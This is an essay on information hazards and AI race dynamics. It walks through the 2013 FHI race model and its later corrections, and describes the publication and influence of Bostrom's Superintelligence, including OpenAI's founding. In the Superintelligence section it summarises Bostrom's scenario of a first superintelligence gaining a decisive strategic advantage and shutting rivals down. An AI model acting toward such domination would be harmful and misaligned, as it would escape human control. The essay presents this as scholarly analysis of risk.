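Under the principle, the institute should probably have consulted the few people who had thought about the question, preferably including some who disagreed with the institute, and required a larger expected benefit if they were divided. If most of them had wanted a joint warning that needed FHI's signature, the institute should not have blocked it, even if reluctant to sign. The principle is not a general argument for private briefings, since Rotblat's confidences were private too. Following existing customs, as the principle recommends, would have favoured ordinary academic publication, which FHI chose, though scholars usually publish that way anyway.

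FHI staff applied the idea publicly to biology. In 2017 news spread that researchers had built horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from DNA fragments ordered by post. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the curse. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that two leading journals had rejected the study before a third published it in January 2018. This seems to fit the model, since one willing journal was enough to get the study published, though the rejections may have had nothing to do with safety. The researchers' sponsor had also made the general idea of the study public in a press release ten months before publication.

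There is no comparable example for the institute's own work on AI. Neither version of the paper on the curse mentions AI, and Armstrong's advice is for companies that release new technology, not for scholars who write about it. Sandberg gives the release of a potential information hazard as an example of the curse, and would rather build institutions that coordinate people's actions than rely on conformity. He also says FHI researchers helped other organisations with their policies on information hazards, but his account of FHI's AI research does not mention the curse. Members may have discussed the curse privately when deciding what to publish about AI, but none of these works records this.

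## The 2013 model of an AI race

In October 2013, FHI published *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which applied the idea of an information hazard to AI. The paper presents a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first AI, where each can get ahead by skimping on safety. In the model, the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more about one another's abilities.

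Carl Shulman, Armstrong and Bostrom's co-author, was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He and Armstrong had announced a model of this kind more than two years earlier, in an extended abstract for an essay collection on the "technological singularity". Shulman and Armstrong (2011) wrote that a state might launch an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain a few months' lead, and could then use its AI to speed up research until its rivals were many generations of technology behind. They said that the danger of an accident would depend on the number of competitors, how much luck affects development times, the rate at which a developer can trade safety for speed, and how much each wants to be first to build a safe AI. The 2013 model leaves out luck, an omission that later turned out to matter.

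### The rules of the race

The model has n teams. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, with each 0.1 increase in its safety level lowering its score by 0.1.

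The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' safety levels have no effect on the outcome.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A team does not mind who wins when e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster when e = 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave aside teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

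The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. A team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions. That is enough for the weakest team to beat a careful leader if µ is 0.1, but usually not if µ is 10, because the difference in skill is too large.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each slightly reducing its precautions in response to the others. They then calculate the chance of disaster when teams know no one's capability, including their own, when each team knows only its own, and when all teams know every team's capability.

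### Nobody knows who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues thought that the case where a team does not know its own capability was close to the real state of AI research in 2013. Organisations knew what money and people they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would work.

Since the teams have nothing to tell them apart, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. That costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to move in either direction when gain and cost are equal, which gives

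s = µ/(en),

or total safety if that number is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero.

With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 2, s is 1, so there is no disaster. With five teams and the other numbers unchanged, s falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. The benefit of skimping on safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, because ε/µ does not contain n. But a team suffers from its own recklessness only if it wins, which happens one time in five when there are five teams.

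### Each team knows its own capability

A team with capability x can now choose its safety level to match. In equilibrium a stronger team always has a higher score, so the team wins if every rival is weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. If it cuts its safety slightly, it overtakes rivals that are just a little stronger, but it also runs more risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

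s = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they are likely to lose if they play safe, and strong teams can afford to be careful.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, this becomes s = x/2. The stronger team wins, and its x is the larger of two random numbers between 0 and 2, which is 4/3 on average. The winner's average safety level is therefore 2/3, and the chance of disaster is 1/3.

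To get the general result, Armstrong and colleagues multiply the risk 1 − s(x) by the probability density that the winner has capability x, which is nxⁿ⁻¹/µⁿ, and integrate from 0 to µ. When µ is below en − e + 1, the answer is

1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)).

The numerator is n times µ, though in the report it is easy to misread as µ to the power n. Both readings give the same result in the example with two teams, because 2 × 2 and 2² are both 4. With five teams, the correct formula gives a 67% chance of disaster, while the misreading gives −7%, which is impossible.

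### Everyone knows everything

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the strongest team and the runner-up matters. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's level, s, so its AI would work with probability less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The runner-up prefers to gamble once s exceeds Δ/e, so the leader can raise its safety level to that point and still win.

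With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that is 1 or more ahead takes no risk. With two teams and µ = 2, a gap that large occurs in only a quarter of races. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 5/12, or about 42%.

The table compares this case with two others, worked out from the same formulas.

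| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 42% |

The model is useful for showing whether a change raises or lowers the risk. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows the value of µ for AI or whether safety and speed trade off linearly.

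### A hazard with exceptions

In every column, the teams are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "we'd be better off not knowing" and describe this as a special case of an information hazard.

In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues go further and write that danger increases the more teams know about each other and about themselves. Their own formulas do not fully support this. In the last column, where enmity is lower and skill matters less, the chance of disaster falls from 56% to 42% when private knowledge becomes public. In the column with five teams, the difference between private and public knowledge is only half a percentage point. At maximum enmity, private and public knowledge are equally dangerous for any µ up to 1. They do say in the body of the paper that public information can be safer when µ and e are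 both low, but the abstract omits this.

Public knowledge of capabilities does much more harm when skill matters a lot. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, the chance of disaster is 8% if capabilities are private and 23% if they are public. A careless winner is rare under private information because every team in the race must be weak. Under public information, even a strong leader will be careless if the runner-up is close behind.

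Extra teams usually increase the risk, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, because a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. At e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues draw practical advice from the model. Funders could favour research in which risk-taking brings little advantage. Nations and groups could build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge their projects, which would reduce enmity and the number of teams. Teams could also make agreements that take them out of the Nash equilibrium.

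"Racing to the Precipice" is more hesitant in its advice about information. It says outsiders will probably have limited influence over what teams know. Where outsiders do have influence, they could encourage teams to share knowledge of their capabilities if µ and enmity are both low, and to keep it secret if either is high. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. This is a serious difficulty because the advice would have hostile teams keep secrets when they are the teams that most need to build trust.

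### What happens when the leader can lose

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck, and a weaker team may find the answer first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that it can reverse the result about public information.

They consider two states that race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Capabilities, safety levels, scores and enmity work as before. But if one state's score is d higher than the other's, it wins with probability

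1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the winner is decided by a coin toss. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time at m = 1 and 95% of the time at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the higher score wins for certain and the model turns back into the one from 2013.

Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart compete less, because the laggard has little hope of winning and the leader has little fear of losing. States that learn they are nearly level cut their precautions drastically. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, the harm among close competitors can outweigh the benefit among distant ones. In a less decisive race, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, which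 of the two is safer changes at m = 6.

Luck changes the result because it makes corner-cutting less rewarding. If two states know they are level and the higher score always wins, either can win by dropping a few precautions. If chance plays a large part, the same cut improves the odds only slightly, so both states quickly become more careful. A state that cannot see its rival responds less to an increase in the role of chance, at least at first, because it is already allowing for a range of possible opponents and its odds against most of them barely change.

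*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier version of the paper, states in its abstract that the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that public information is more dangerous than private "only holds under high decisiveness". The other 2013 findings hold up better. States that do not know even their own capabilities are still at least as safe as those that do. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, and so are races between states with greater enmity.

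The example with µ = 1.44 is mild. The 2013 formulas give it a chance of disaster of about 49.5% whether capabilities are private or public, so the original information hazard was almost absent at those values anyway. The correction is still useful because it identifies a condition that someone could look for in a real race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a field matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what they had to do. If AI follows the same pattern, rivals would do better to be open about their capabilities early on and more guarded near the end. That would favour openness in the AI research of 2013, which Armstrong and colleagues described as deeply uncertain.

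The historical evidence is weaker than the mathematics. Emery-Xu and colleagues match four cases to the four combinations of public or private information and large or small gaps. Their best case is the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States raced to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Reliable public knowledge might have prevented much of this race. It might also have kept physicists like Rotblat, who feared a German atomic bomb, from starting work on one.

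South Africa's secret nuclear programme is a less convincing example. Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to show that secrecy can prevent a race between close competitors, but South Africa was never close to the superpowers in nuclear technology. The four cases could not test the model anyway, because a different selection might have supported a different conclusion.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that competitors will ease off once they know they are behind. People played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. This fits the idea that weak competitors gamble. But a player who is slightly behind may behave differently from one who is hopelessly behind.

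Both models also treat the race as a single decision. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) modelled a race that unfolds over time, in which a laggard can sometimes agree to give up one kind of technology in return for the leader's discoveries in others. Such a bargain would be a more specific version of the sharing that Armstrong and colleagues recommended. In a race that lasts for years, secrecy may also do harm that the 2013 model cannot capture. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that two firms have more trouble sustaining a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities.

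In the 2013 model, only the winner's safety level affected the risk of disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also account for the loser, which may have run dangerous tests during the race. If the loser's carelessness can also cause a disaster, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears only part of the consequences of its own risk-taking. When neither state knows its capability and enmity is at its maximum, splitting responsibility equally between winner and loser can halve the safety level they choose.

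### What a warning would change

The information in the 2013 paper's model is about how capable each team is. A laboratory that publishes its test results might reveal that it is six months ahead of a rival, but a philosopher who warns that superintelligence may be both powerful and dangerous does not reveal any team's position. So although the paper was written at FHI, uses the term "information hazard" and concerns a race, it is not an argument for keeping quiet about AI in general.

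Warnings about AI could start a race or make one fiercer. In the model, a warning could increase n by prompting a government that had ignored AI to enter. It could also increase e, the level of enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, but also because the technology is so powerful that losing would be a disaster. A minister who hears that the first superintelligence may rule the world has a new reason to fear losing, even to a friendly country.

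The effect could be large. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams that do not know their capabilities choose total safety. If a warning persuades both that a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, e rises to 1 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. If the same warning also brings in a third team, the chance reaches 67%. These increases do not depend on what the teams know about each other.

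A warning might also affect beliefs about decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress could make states take needless risks. Telling governments that a lead of a few weeks will settle everything amounts to telling them that m is high.

However, the model leaves out the main benefit of a warning, because its teams already know exactly how likely their AI is to cause a disaster at each level of safety. In 2013 many AI researchers and nearly all politicians had never considered that AI might cause one. A team that does not believe in the danger has no reason to give up any speed for safety, so it would set s at 0. In the model, disaster is certain if such a team wins, so telling it the truth could only help.

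The two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives this benefit a more formal basis. Each firm decides at every moment how fast to develop its technology. When the hazard is low, the firms race, and if they start level, no equilibrium keeps both of them going slowly. At intermediate levels of hazard, they may race or hold back. A higher hazard favours holding back. The firms in the model know the hazard, but if real firms underestimate it, a credible warning should push them towards holding back.

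A warning about AI conveys that the technology is both powerful and dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' result does not help predict whether a minister or chief executive would remember the power or the danger.

### The worry in writing

Writers on AI risk had discussed international competition for some years before the 2013 report, though at first they had a different worry. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, addressed a dispute over whether regulation could slow the development of AI. Some authors wanted regulation to allow more time for making intelligent machines safe. Their opponents replied that it would fail because countries compete, and some cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation. In the abstract, Shulman asks how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. The abstract presents rivalry as an obstacle to control, and does not suggest that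 discussing the danger may create the rivalry.

The philosopher David Chalmers came closer to that thought in a footnote to a 2010 journal article on the singularity. He had discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, including whether the American government might try to prevent advanced AI because of its risks. The consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race "once the potential consequences of an intelligence explosion are registered". On this account the race begins when governments understand what is at stake, and both the West Point discussion and the published footnote could have contributed to that understanding.

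Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* in December 2013 and revised it until 2016. It cites FHI's report, which had appeared two months earlier. A friend had told him that if the idea of an AI arms race became too widely known, governments might take it seriously and start the race earlier, leaving less time to prepare. Tomasik warned in his summary against popularising the argument too openly, and he told readers to take the information hazard seriously and remember the unilateralist's curse. If open discussion proved too dangerous, he suggested, people could promote international cooperation for other reasons, without mentioning AI.

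This is the clearest statement of the worry from the period, but Tomasik, writing publicly, did not find it very persuasive. His "gut feeling" was that talking about arms races was not too risky. He argued that films had already made powerful AI a familiar idea, and that governments could not work out how to verify an agreement without knowing what they were dealing with. If they thought about the problem decades in advance, they would have time to negotiate and less cause to panic. He also thought the argument for cooperation was more convincing when it included the reason for cooperating. He noted that this friend was the only person he had heard criticise public talk of arms races.

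Tomasik's note therefore shows that the worry existed in circles close to FHI by the end of 2013, and that at least one well-connected writer thought it was unusual. He may have been right, or others may have held the same view and kept it to themselves, as the view gave them reason to do.

FHI published its model openly as its first technical report of 2013. MIRI announced the report on its website, and a journal published it in 2016. The report names no country or company, so it is less likely to alarm military readers than the 2011 abstract, which mentioned an "AI Manhattan Project". The lack of names may have been a precaution, but more probably it came from turning the argument into algebra, since two of the researchers had already put the more vivid version online. The report cites Bostrom's typology of information hazards and applies it to its own result, but does not consider whether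 describing a race could encourage one. The researchers hoped the model would help people plan for and regulate AI, which it could do only if those people read it.

By 2018 the worry had become a respectable academic subject. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of two colleagues whom Armstrong and his co-authors had thanked for helpful discussions, later worked at Cambridge and co-wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh 2018). The paper distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of describing AI development as a race. These risks included corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked what researchers should do about them and looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration. The paper shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI, ethics and society.

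This advice concerned how people talk and did not require anyone to stop talking. It also came after the language of a race had spread well beyond scholars, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh referred to national plans such as China's. That language has since become more prominent. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based largely on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes how the biggest technology companies promote the idea of a race with China. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) takes up Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's distinction and argues that a race makes safety precautions less likely, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". A narrative could plausibly have that effect when ministers and executives keep repeating it, but it is much less plausible that any of them got it from the 2013 model, which appeared in an eight-page technical report about Nash equilibria.

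## Superintelligence, the book that reached a mass audience

Few people outside the field read the 2013 report on AI races, but Bostrom's next major work on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014), became a *New York Times* bestseller. In it, Bostrom wrote that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain control of the world. An author worried about starting a race would have had good reason to leave that out, so the book is the strongest evidence against the view that FHI held back.

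Bostrom may not have expected so many readers. He says in the preface that he wrote for "an earlier time-slice of myself" and that this audience might be small, though he tried to make the book easy to read and thought many people could follow it. He also did not guard its ideas closely. Only a select group read the 2011 draft, but according to the acknowledgements, many of the book's ideas spread into a wider conversation while he was writing it.

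### The prize for coming first

The claim about control of the world depends on what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for "complete world domination". Whether the leading project gets one depends mainly on the speed of the "takeoff", the transition from human-level AI to AI far more capable than humans. The leader will almost certainly finish a takeoff of days or weeks before any other project has started its own, but if the takeoff lasts decades, several projects may advance together without any of them dominating.

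Bostrom estimates how big a lead to expect by looking at six technologies over which the superpowers competed, including the fission bomb and human spaceflight. The gap between the leader and its nearest rival ranged from about one month to 60 months. Leads of that size are longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one.

Even a takeoff of moderate speed could produce a single winner. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to AI that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the first milestone, and can use its new abilities to shut the rival down.

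Bostrom compares this with the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Prominent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated launching or threatening a nuclear first strike to preserve that monopoly. The American government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, which Stalin rejected. Bostrom thinks that a superintelligent machine would have fewer reasons than a government to pass up such a chance. He adds that if a leading nation could unite the world without bloodshed and for everyone's benefit, it is not clear that there would be "even a cogent moral objection", which a defence ministry could easily read as encouragement.

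In the same chapter, Bostrom writes that governments that believed all this would probably try to nationalise any promising project on their own territory, and might steal or destroy projects elsewhere. In 2014 intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for such projects, presumably because nearly everyone thought superintelligence was remote. Bostrom expected them to look harder once prestigious scientists thought otherwise.

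He then remarks that private individuals have the best chance of reducing the risk as long as the "big players", such as states, remain largely oblivious. This is the closest the chapter comes to giving a strategic reason for leaving governments alone. But he concludes only that activists may want to plan mostly for such scenarios. He includes cases where early activism changes whether states get involved and with what attitude, and activists could hardly change a state's attitude without talking to it.

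### Which technology should come first

The last two chapters turn from prediction to advice. Bostrom recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect us. His reason is that even if every possible technology arrives eventually, it still matters when, who builds it and in what circumstances. This is his answer to the common objection that holding back a dangerous technology is pointless because somebody will develop it anyway. He also notes that scientists almost never use that argument against an increase in their own funding.

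Superintelligence is hard to place in this scheme because it could be both a danger and a protection. A safe superintelligence might protect people from advanced nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not protect them from superintelligence. If both are coming, it seems better to get superintelligence first, so that people face only one of the two dangers unaided. This argument is only about the order in which they arrive. Bostrom thinks superintelligence would probably be safer if it came later, because most of the best ideas about how to control it were less than ten years old and researchers needed time to find better ones. He tentatively concludes that faster progress in computer hardware is undesirable.

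These conclusions assume that future generations count as much as people alive today. If only existing people count, the advice shifts towards hurrying, because almost all of them will be dead within a century unless some radical technology saves them. In an endnote to chapter 14, Bostrom supposes that 1% of people die each year and that the arrival of superintelligence carries a 20% risk of extinction. Bringing it forward by a year might then be worth raising the risk to 21%.

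### Rivals and partners

Bostrom says that a "race dynamic" exists whenever one project fears that another will overtake it, even if there is no real competitor. The Allies built the atomic bomb as fast as they did because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one.

Bostrom's summary of the 2013 model, in a box for general readers, is blunter than the original. He writes that "the models are unequivocal": information about the teams' positions makes a race more dangerous on average. He leaves out the exceptions that the 2013 formulas allow.

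The book also covers a danger that the model omits. A nation that is losing the race might attack the leader, and the leader, expecting this, might strike first. Competition between companies or universities would be less violent, but Bostrom thinks it could be almost as harmful, because most of the expected damage comes from neglected precautions.

Collaboration would give developers less reason to rush and more opportunity to share ideas about control. It should also spread the benefits more widely, which Bostrom argues even selfish people should want. If nobody else lives in the observable universe, it has more than one galaxy for every person alive, and most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies. This argument does not work for everyone. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world will not settle for an equal share,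 and a utilitarian may think a billion galaxies are a billion times better than one.

Bostrom is less sure how to bring about collaboration. An international project would need such tight security that its scientists might have to live in isolation, and he doubts that anyone could achieve that level of security yet. Agreeing early would help, because everyone has a reason to share while nobody knows who will win, but a joint project that started early might bring superintelligence closer. So he suggests beginning with a moral norm, the *common good principle*, that superintelligence should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could adopt a "windfall clause", for example, promising to distribute any profits above a trillion dollars a year to everyone. The promise would cost it almost nothing, since hardly any company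 expects to earn that much.

*Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to these pages, quotes the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He agreed with much of the discussion but objected that many of the proposals depend on AI having low "recalcitrance", meaning that an AI is easy to make more intelligent once it has reached a certain level. If improving it further is hard, the contest may look more like ordinary industrial competition.

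### What Bostrom asked of his readers

The final chapter, "Crunch time", is short and cautious. Bostrom warns that well-meant action could make matters worse. He prefers work that would help across a wide range of possible futures and that a little extra effort could noticeably advance, and he picks out two aims that meet both criteria.

Bostrom recommends "strategic analysis", the search for ideas that would change our minds about what is desirable, and building a community of capable people and donors who take the future seriously. He wants the early funders to be astute and altruistic because they can shape the field's culture before people with worse motives arrive, and he would give up some technical progress to recruit people who care about safety and truth. He also recommends that AI researchers work on technical safety, improve their practices, and commit publicly to the common good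 principle.

Apart from his request to AI researchers, the programme in these two chapters consists of research and recruitment, much like what FHI was already doing. The request is a mild form of advocacy, aimed at a profession. He never asks readers to petition a government, organise a protest or demand a law.

The chapter does discuss information hazards. Research on controlling AI may also help people build it, so Bostrom wants researchers to be careful about what they release. He was recommending the first kind of restraint, withholding findings, in a book for the general public. He says good AI projects need "information continence", the ability to keep secrets, and jokes that academics find this hard because they are used to posting their results on every lamppost. In an endnote he concedes that strategic insight can also be harmful, as in the race model, and that even the study of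 information hazards might reveal something dangerous.

Bostrom applies these warnings to technical results and future strategic findings, but not to *Superintelligence* itself. Yet a bestseller saying that the winner of an AI race could dominate the world is an obvious attention hazard. He comes closest to addressing this in a passage on what happens to advice once it enters politics. He says people will ignore it, misunderstand it or use it for their own ends, and it will "bounce around like a pinball" with effects its author never intended.

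Some people try to exploit this. Bostrom's example is Eric Drexler's argument about molecular nanotechnology. Drexler argued that society will prepare for a dangerous technology only once a large effort to build it is under way. An effort that starts early will take longer to succeed, so we should start at once to have more time to prepare. People who argue this way treat the public as irrational and try to steer it. Bostrom says there may be a moral case for avoiding such arguments, since they make it harder for people to find out what others think and to trust what they say.

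That is a reason not to distort a warning for effect, but it does not settle whether to give the warning at all. Bostrom partly answers that question in the preface, though he does not mention publicity there. He admits that many of his points are probably wrong, but considers the prevailing view, that we can safely ignore superintelligence for now, substantially worse. Someone who believes this will worry more about ignorance than about giving people dangerous ideas.

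### Bostrom in the *New Yorker*

For *The Doomsday Invention*, Khatchadourian (2015) visited the institute the year after the book came out. He writes that Bostrom preferred to be "a cartographer rather than a polemicist", and he sensed in the book an argument under construction and perhaps "a fear of being forthright about it". The explanation Bostrom gives is about reputation. He said that cranks and science-fiction writers had traditionally occupied the subject, and academics did not want anyone to confuse them with "flaky, crackpot type of things". His 2011 typology of information hazards calls this a signaling hazard.

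When Khatchadourian asked to sit in on a discussion at the institute, Bostrom seemed reluctant and hinted that "at some point, one gets into the realm of information hazard". Khatchadourian could not tell whether Bostrom thought a visitor would disturb the meeting or feared that loose talk about something like engineered pathogens would inspire criminals. Bostrom eventually let him watch a session on whether a catastrophe such as a continent-wide famine could lead to human extinction. So Bostrom did think about information hazards when dealing with the press, but nothing in the exchange links this to AI.

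Bostrom travelled abroad nearly every month to speak, including at Google's headquarters, and adjusted his tone to suit his listeners. At the Royal Society in London, he told AI researchers that it would be "tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity". He avoided existential risk there, but urged them to consider the danger of building AI without regard to its ethical design. He told Khatchadourian that he said more about risks than benefits partly because it was more useful to describe the pitfalls than to plan how to furnish "the great palace a thousand years from now".

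### Praise, ridicule and money

The book's most prominent admirers were rich and influential people in technology. Elon Musk, who ran the car maker Tesla, recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, asked during a talk in China how anyone could fail to see "what a huge challenge this is". According to Wikipedia's article *Superintelligence*, he told Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, that he would "highly recommend" the book. Sam Altman, then 29 and newly in charge of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that backs start-ups, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risks of AI, as Ough recounts.

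Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Another leading researcher, whom Khatchadourian quotes without naming, dismissed it as no more of a worry than overpopulation on Mars. Khatchadourian thought the book had helped to polarise the debate, which made it harder for researchers with moderate concerns to voice them in public.

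Even so, some attitudes changed quickly. In January 2015 the physicist Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, held a private meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people who worried about the technology. Bostrom spoke at the meeting, which led to an open letter calling for more work on making AI "robust and beneficial". Many prominent researchers signed it. Musk pledged $10 million for academic research on AI safety, and FHI helped judge the applications. Later that year he gave FHI $1.5 million for a unit to develop policy. Ough describes Musk's donation as the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, and adds that critics later used his enthusiasm against the institute.

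The book helped provide much of what Bostrom had called for in its final chapter, including donors, recruits and research. Tegmark's meeting and the earlier work of other groups also contributed.

### The founding of OpenAI

Musk and Altman praised the book and paid for research, and in 2015 they also helped found OpenAI, a laboratory that set out to build advanced AI and later created ChatGPT. If the book led them to do this, it added a strong competitor to the race it had warned about.

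The best public evidence about their motives comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of secretly turning a charity into a business. KTVU's *Live updates* on the case reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. It put his early funding of OpenAI at $38 million and the company's value by the time of the verdict at $852 billion. According to trial evidence reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the companies run by the founders of Google and Facebook.

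Musk testified that OpenAI essentially came about because of a conversation with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, who called him a "specieist" for putting the survival of humanity above that of AI. He said Google had the money, the computers and the talent, and "there was no counterbalance", as quoted in The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*. Musk was an interested party speaking more than ten years later, and his account suits his case because it presents OpenAI as a public-spirited project from the start.

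On this account, the immediate cause was a quarrel with Page and fear of Google. The book could still have been a background influence. Building a counterweight to Google's AI makes little sense unless you think AI will be extremely powerful and its owner's values will matter a great deal. Both ideas are central to *Superintelligence*, which both men had praised.

But Musk did not need to wait for the book to learn about them. Bostrom thanks him in the acknowledgements for "extensive discussions", along with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders. If Bostrom's warning influenced Musk, it may have reached him privately before the book came out. Joseph Rotblat similarly started something by confiding in a few people.

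OpenAI followed only part of the book's advice. It began as a non-profit, which fits the common good principle, but the book also says that more competitors usually mean more danger and that rivals should merge into fewer teams. DeepMind was already in the lead, and some at FHI were content with that. Khatchadourian quotes Sandberg as saying of DeepMind, "We are happy that they are among the most likely to do it". Sandberg's reason was that its founders recognised some of the problems. But Google had bought DeepMind by then, so anyone who distrusted Google had reason to disagree.

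### Did the warning speed up the race?

*From Technical Goal to Geopolitical Weapon* (2025), an essay on a personal blog, makes the boldest version of the charge. It says that Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage has become "the organizing principle of a new geopolitical arms race". It also attributes to him, in quotation marks, a phrase about a winner imposing its will on "all other intelligences". The phrase does not appear in the chapter where he sets out the idea, but it closely matches a paraphrase in a 2024 Quillette retrospective.

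Quillette compares Bostrom's view with Vladimir Putin's remark to students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The two ideas are alike, but that does not show that one came from the other. Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 abstract and Chalmers's discussion at West Point show that the idea was not new in 2014. Military strategists can also work out for themselves that a powerful technology may give its owner an advantage.

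The race between companies had also started before the book came out. Khatchadourian describes how, from about 2010, large datasets and cheap video-game processors greatly improved deep learning, a method in which layered networks learn patterns from examples. In 2013 DeepMind reported a system that taught itself seven Atari games and beat earlier programs at six of them. Google bought the company within weeks, reportedly for half a billion dollars. IBM had committed more than a billion dollars to Watson after the system won the television quiz *Jeopardy!*.

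These companies didn't need to believe in superintelligence to want better AI. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that improving an algorithm that recommends books on Amazon by 1% is worth a lot of money, and that each gain encourages the next. Progress was also faster than experts expected. In October 2014, the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio said that describing the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later, Google announced a program that wrote captions for pictures.

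Scientists had their own reasons for working on AI. At the Royal Society meeting, Bostrom talked to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who expected political systems to use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research anyway, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Hinton was already motivated to do the research despite his worries, so he didn't need a warning to interest him in it, and one was unlikely to stop him.

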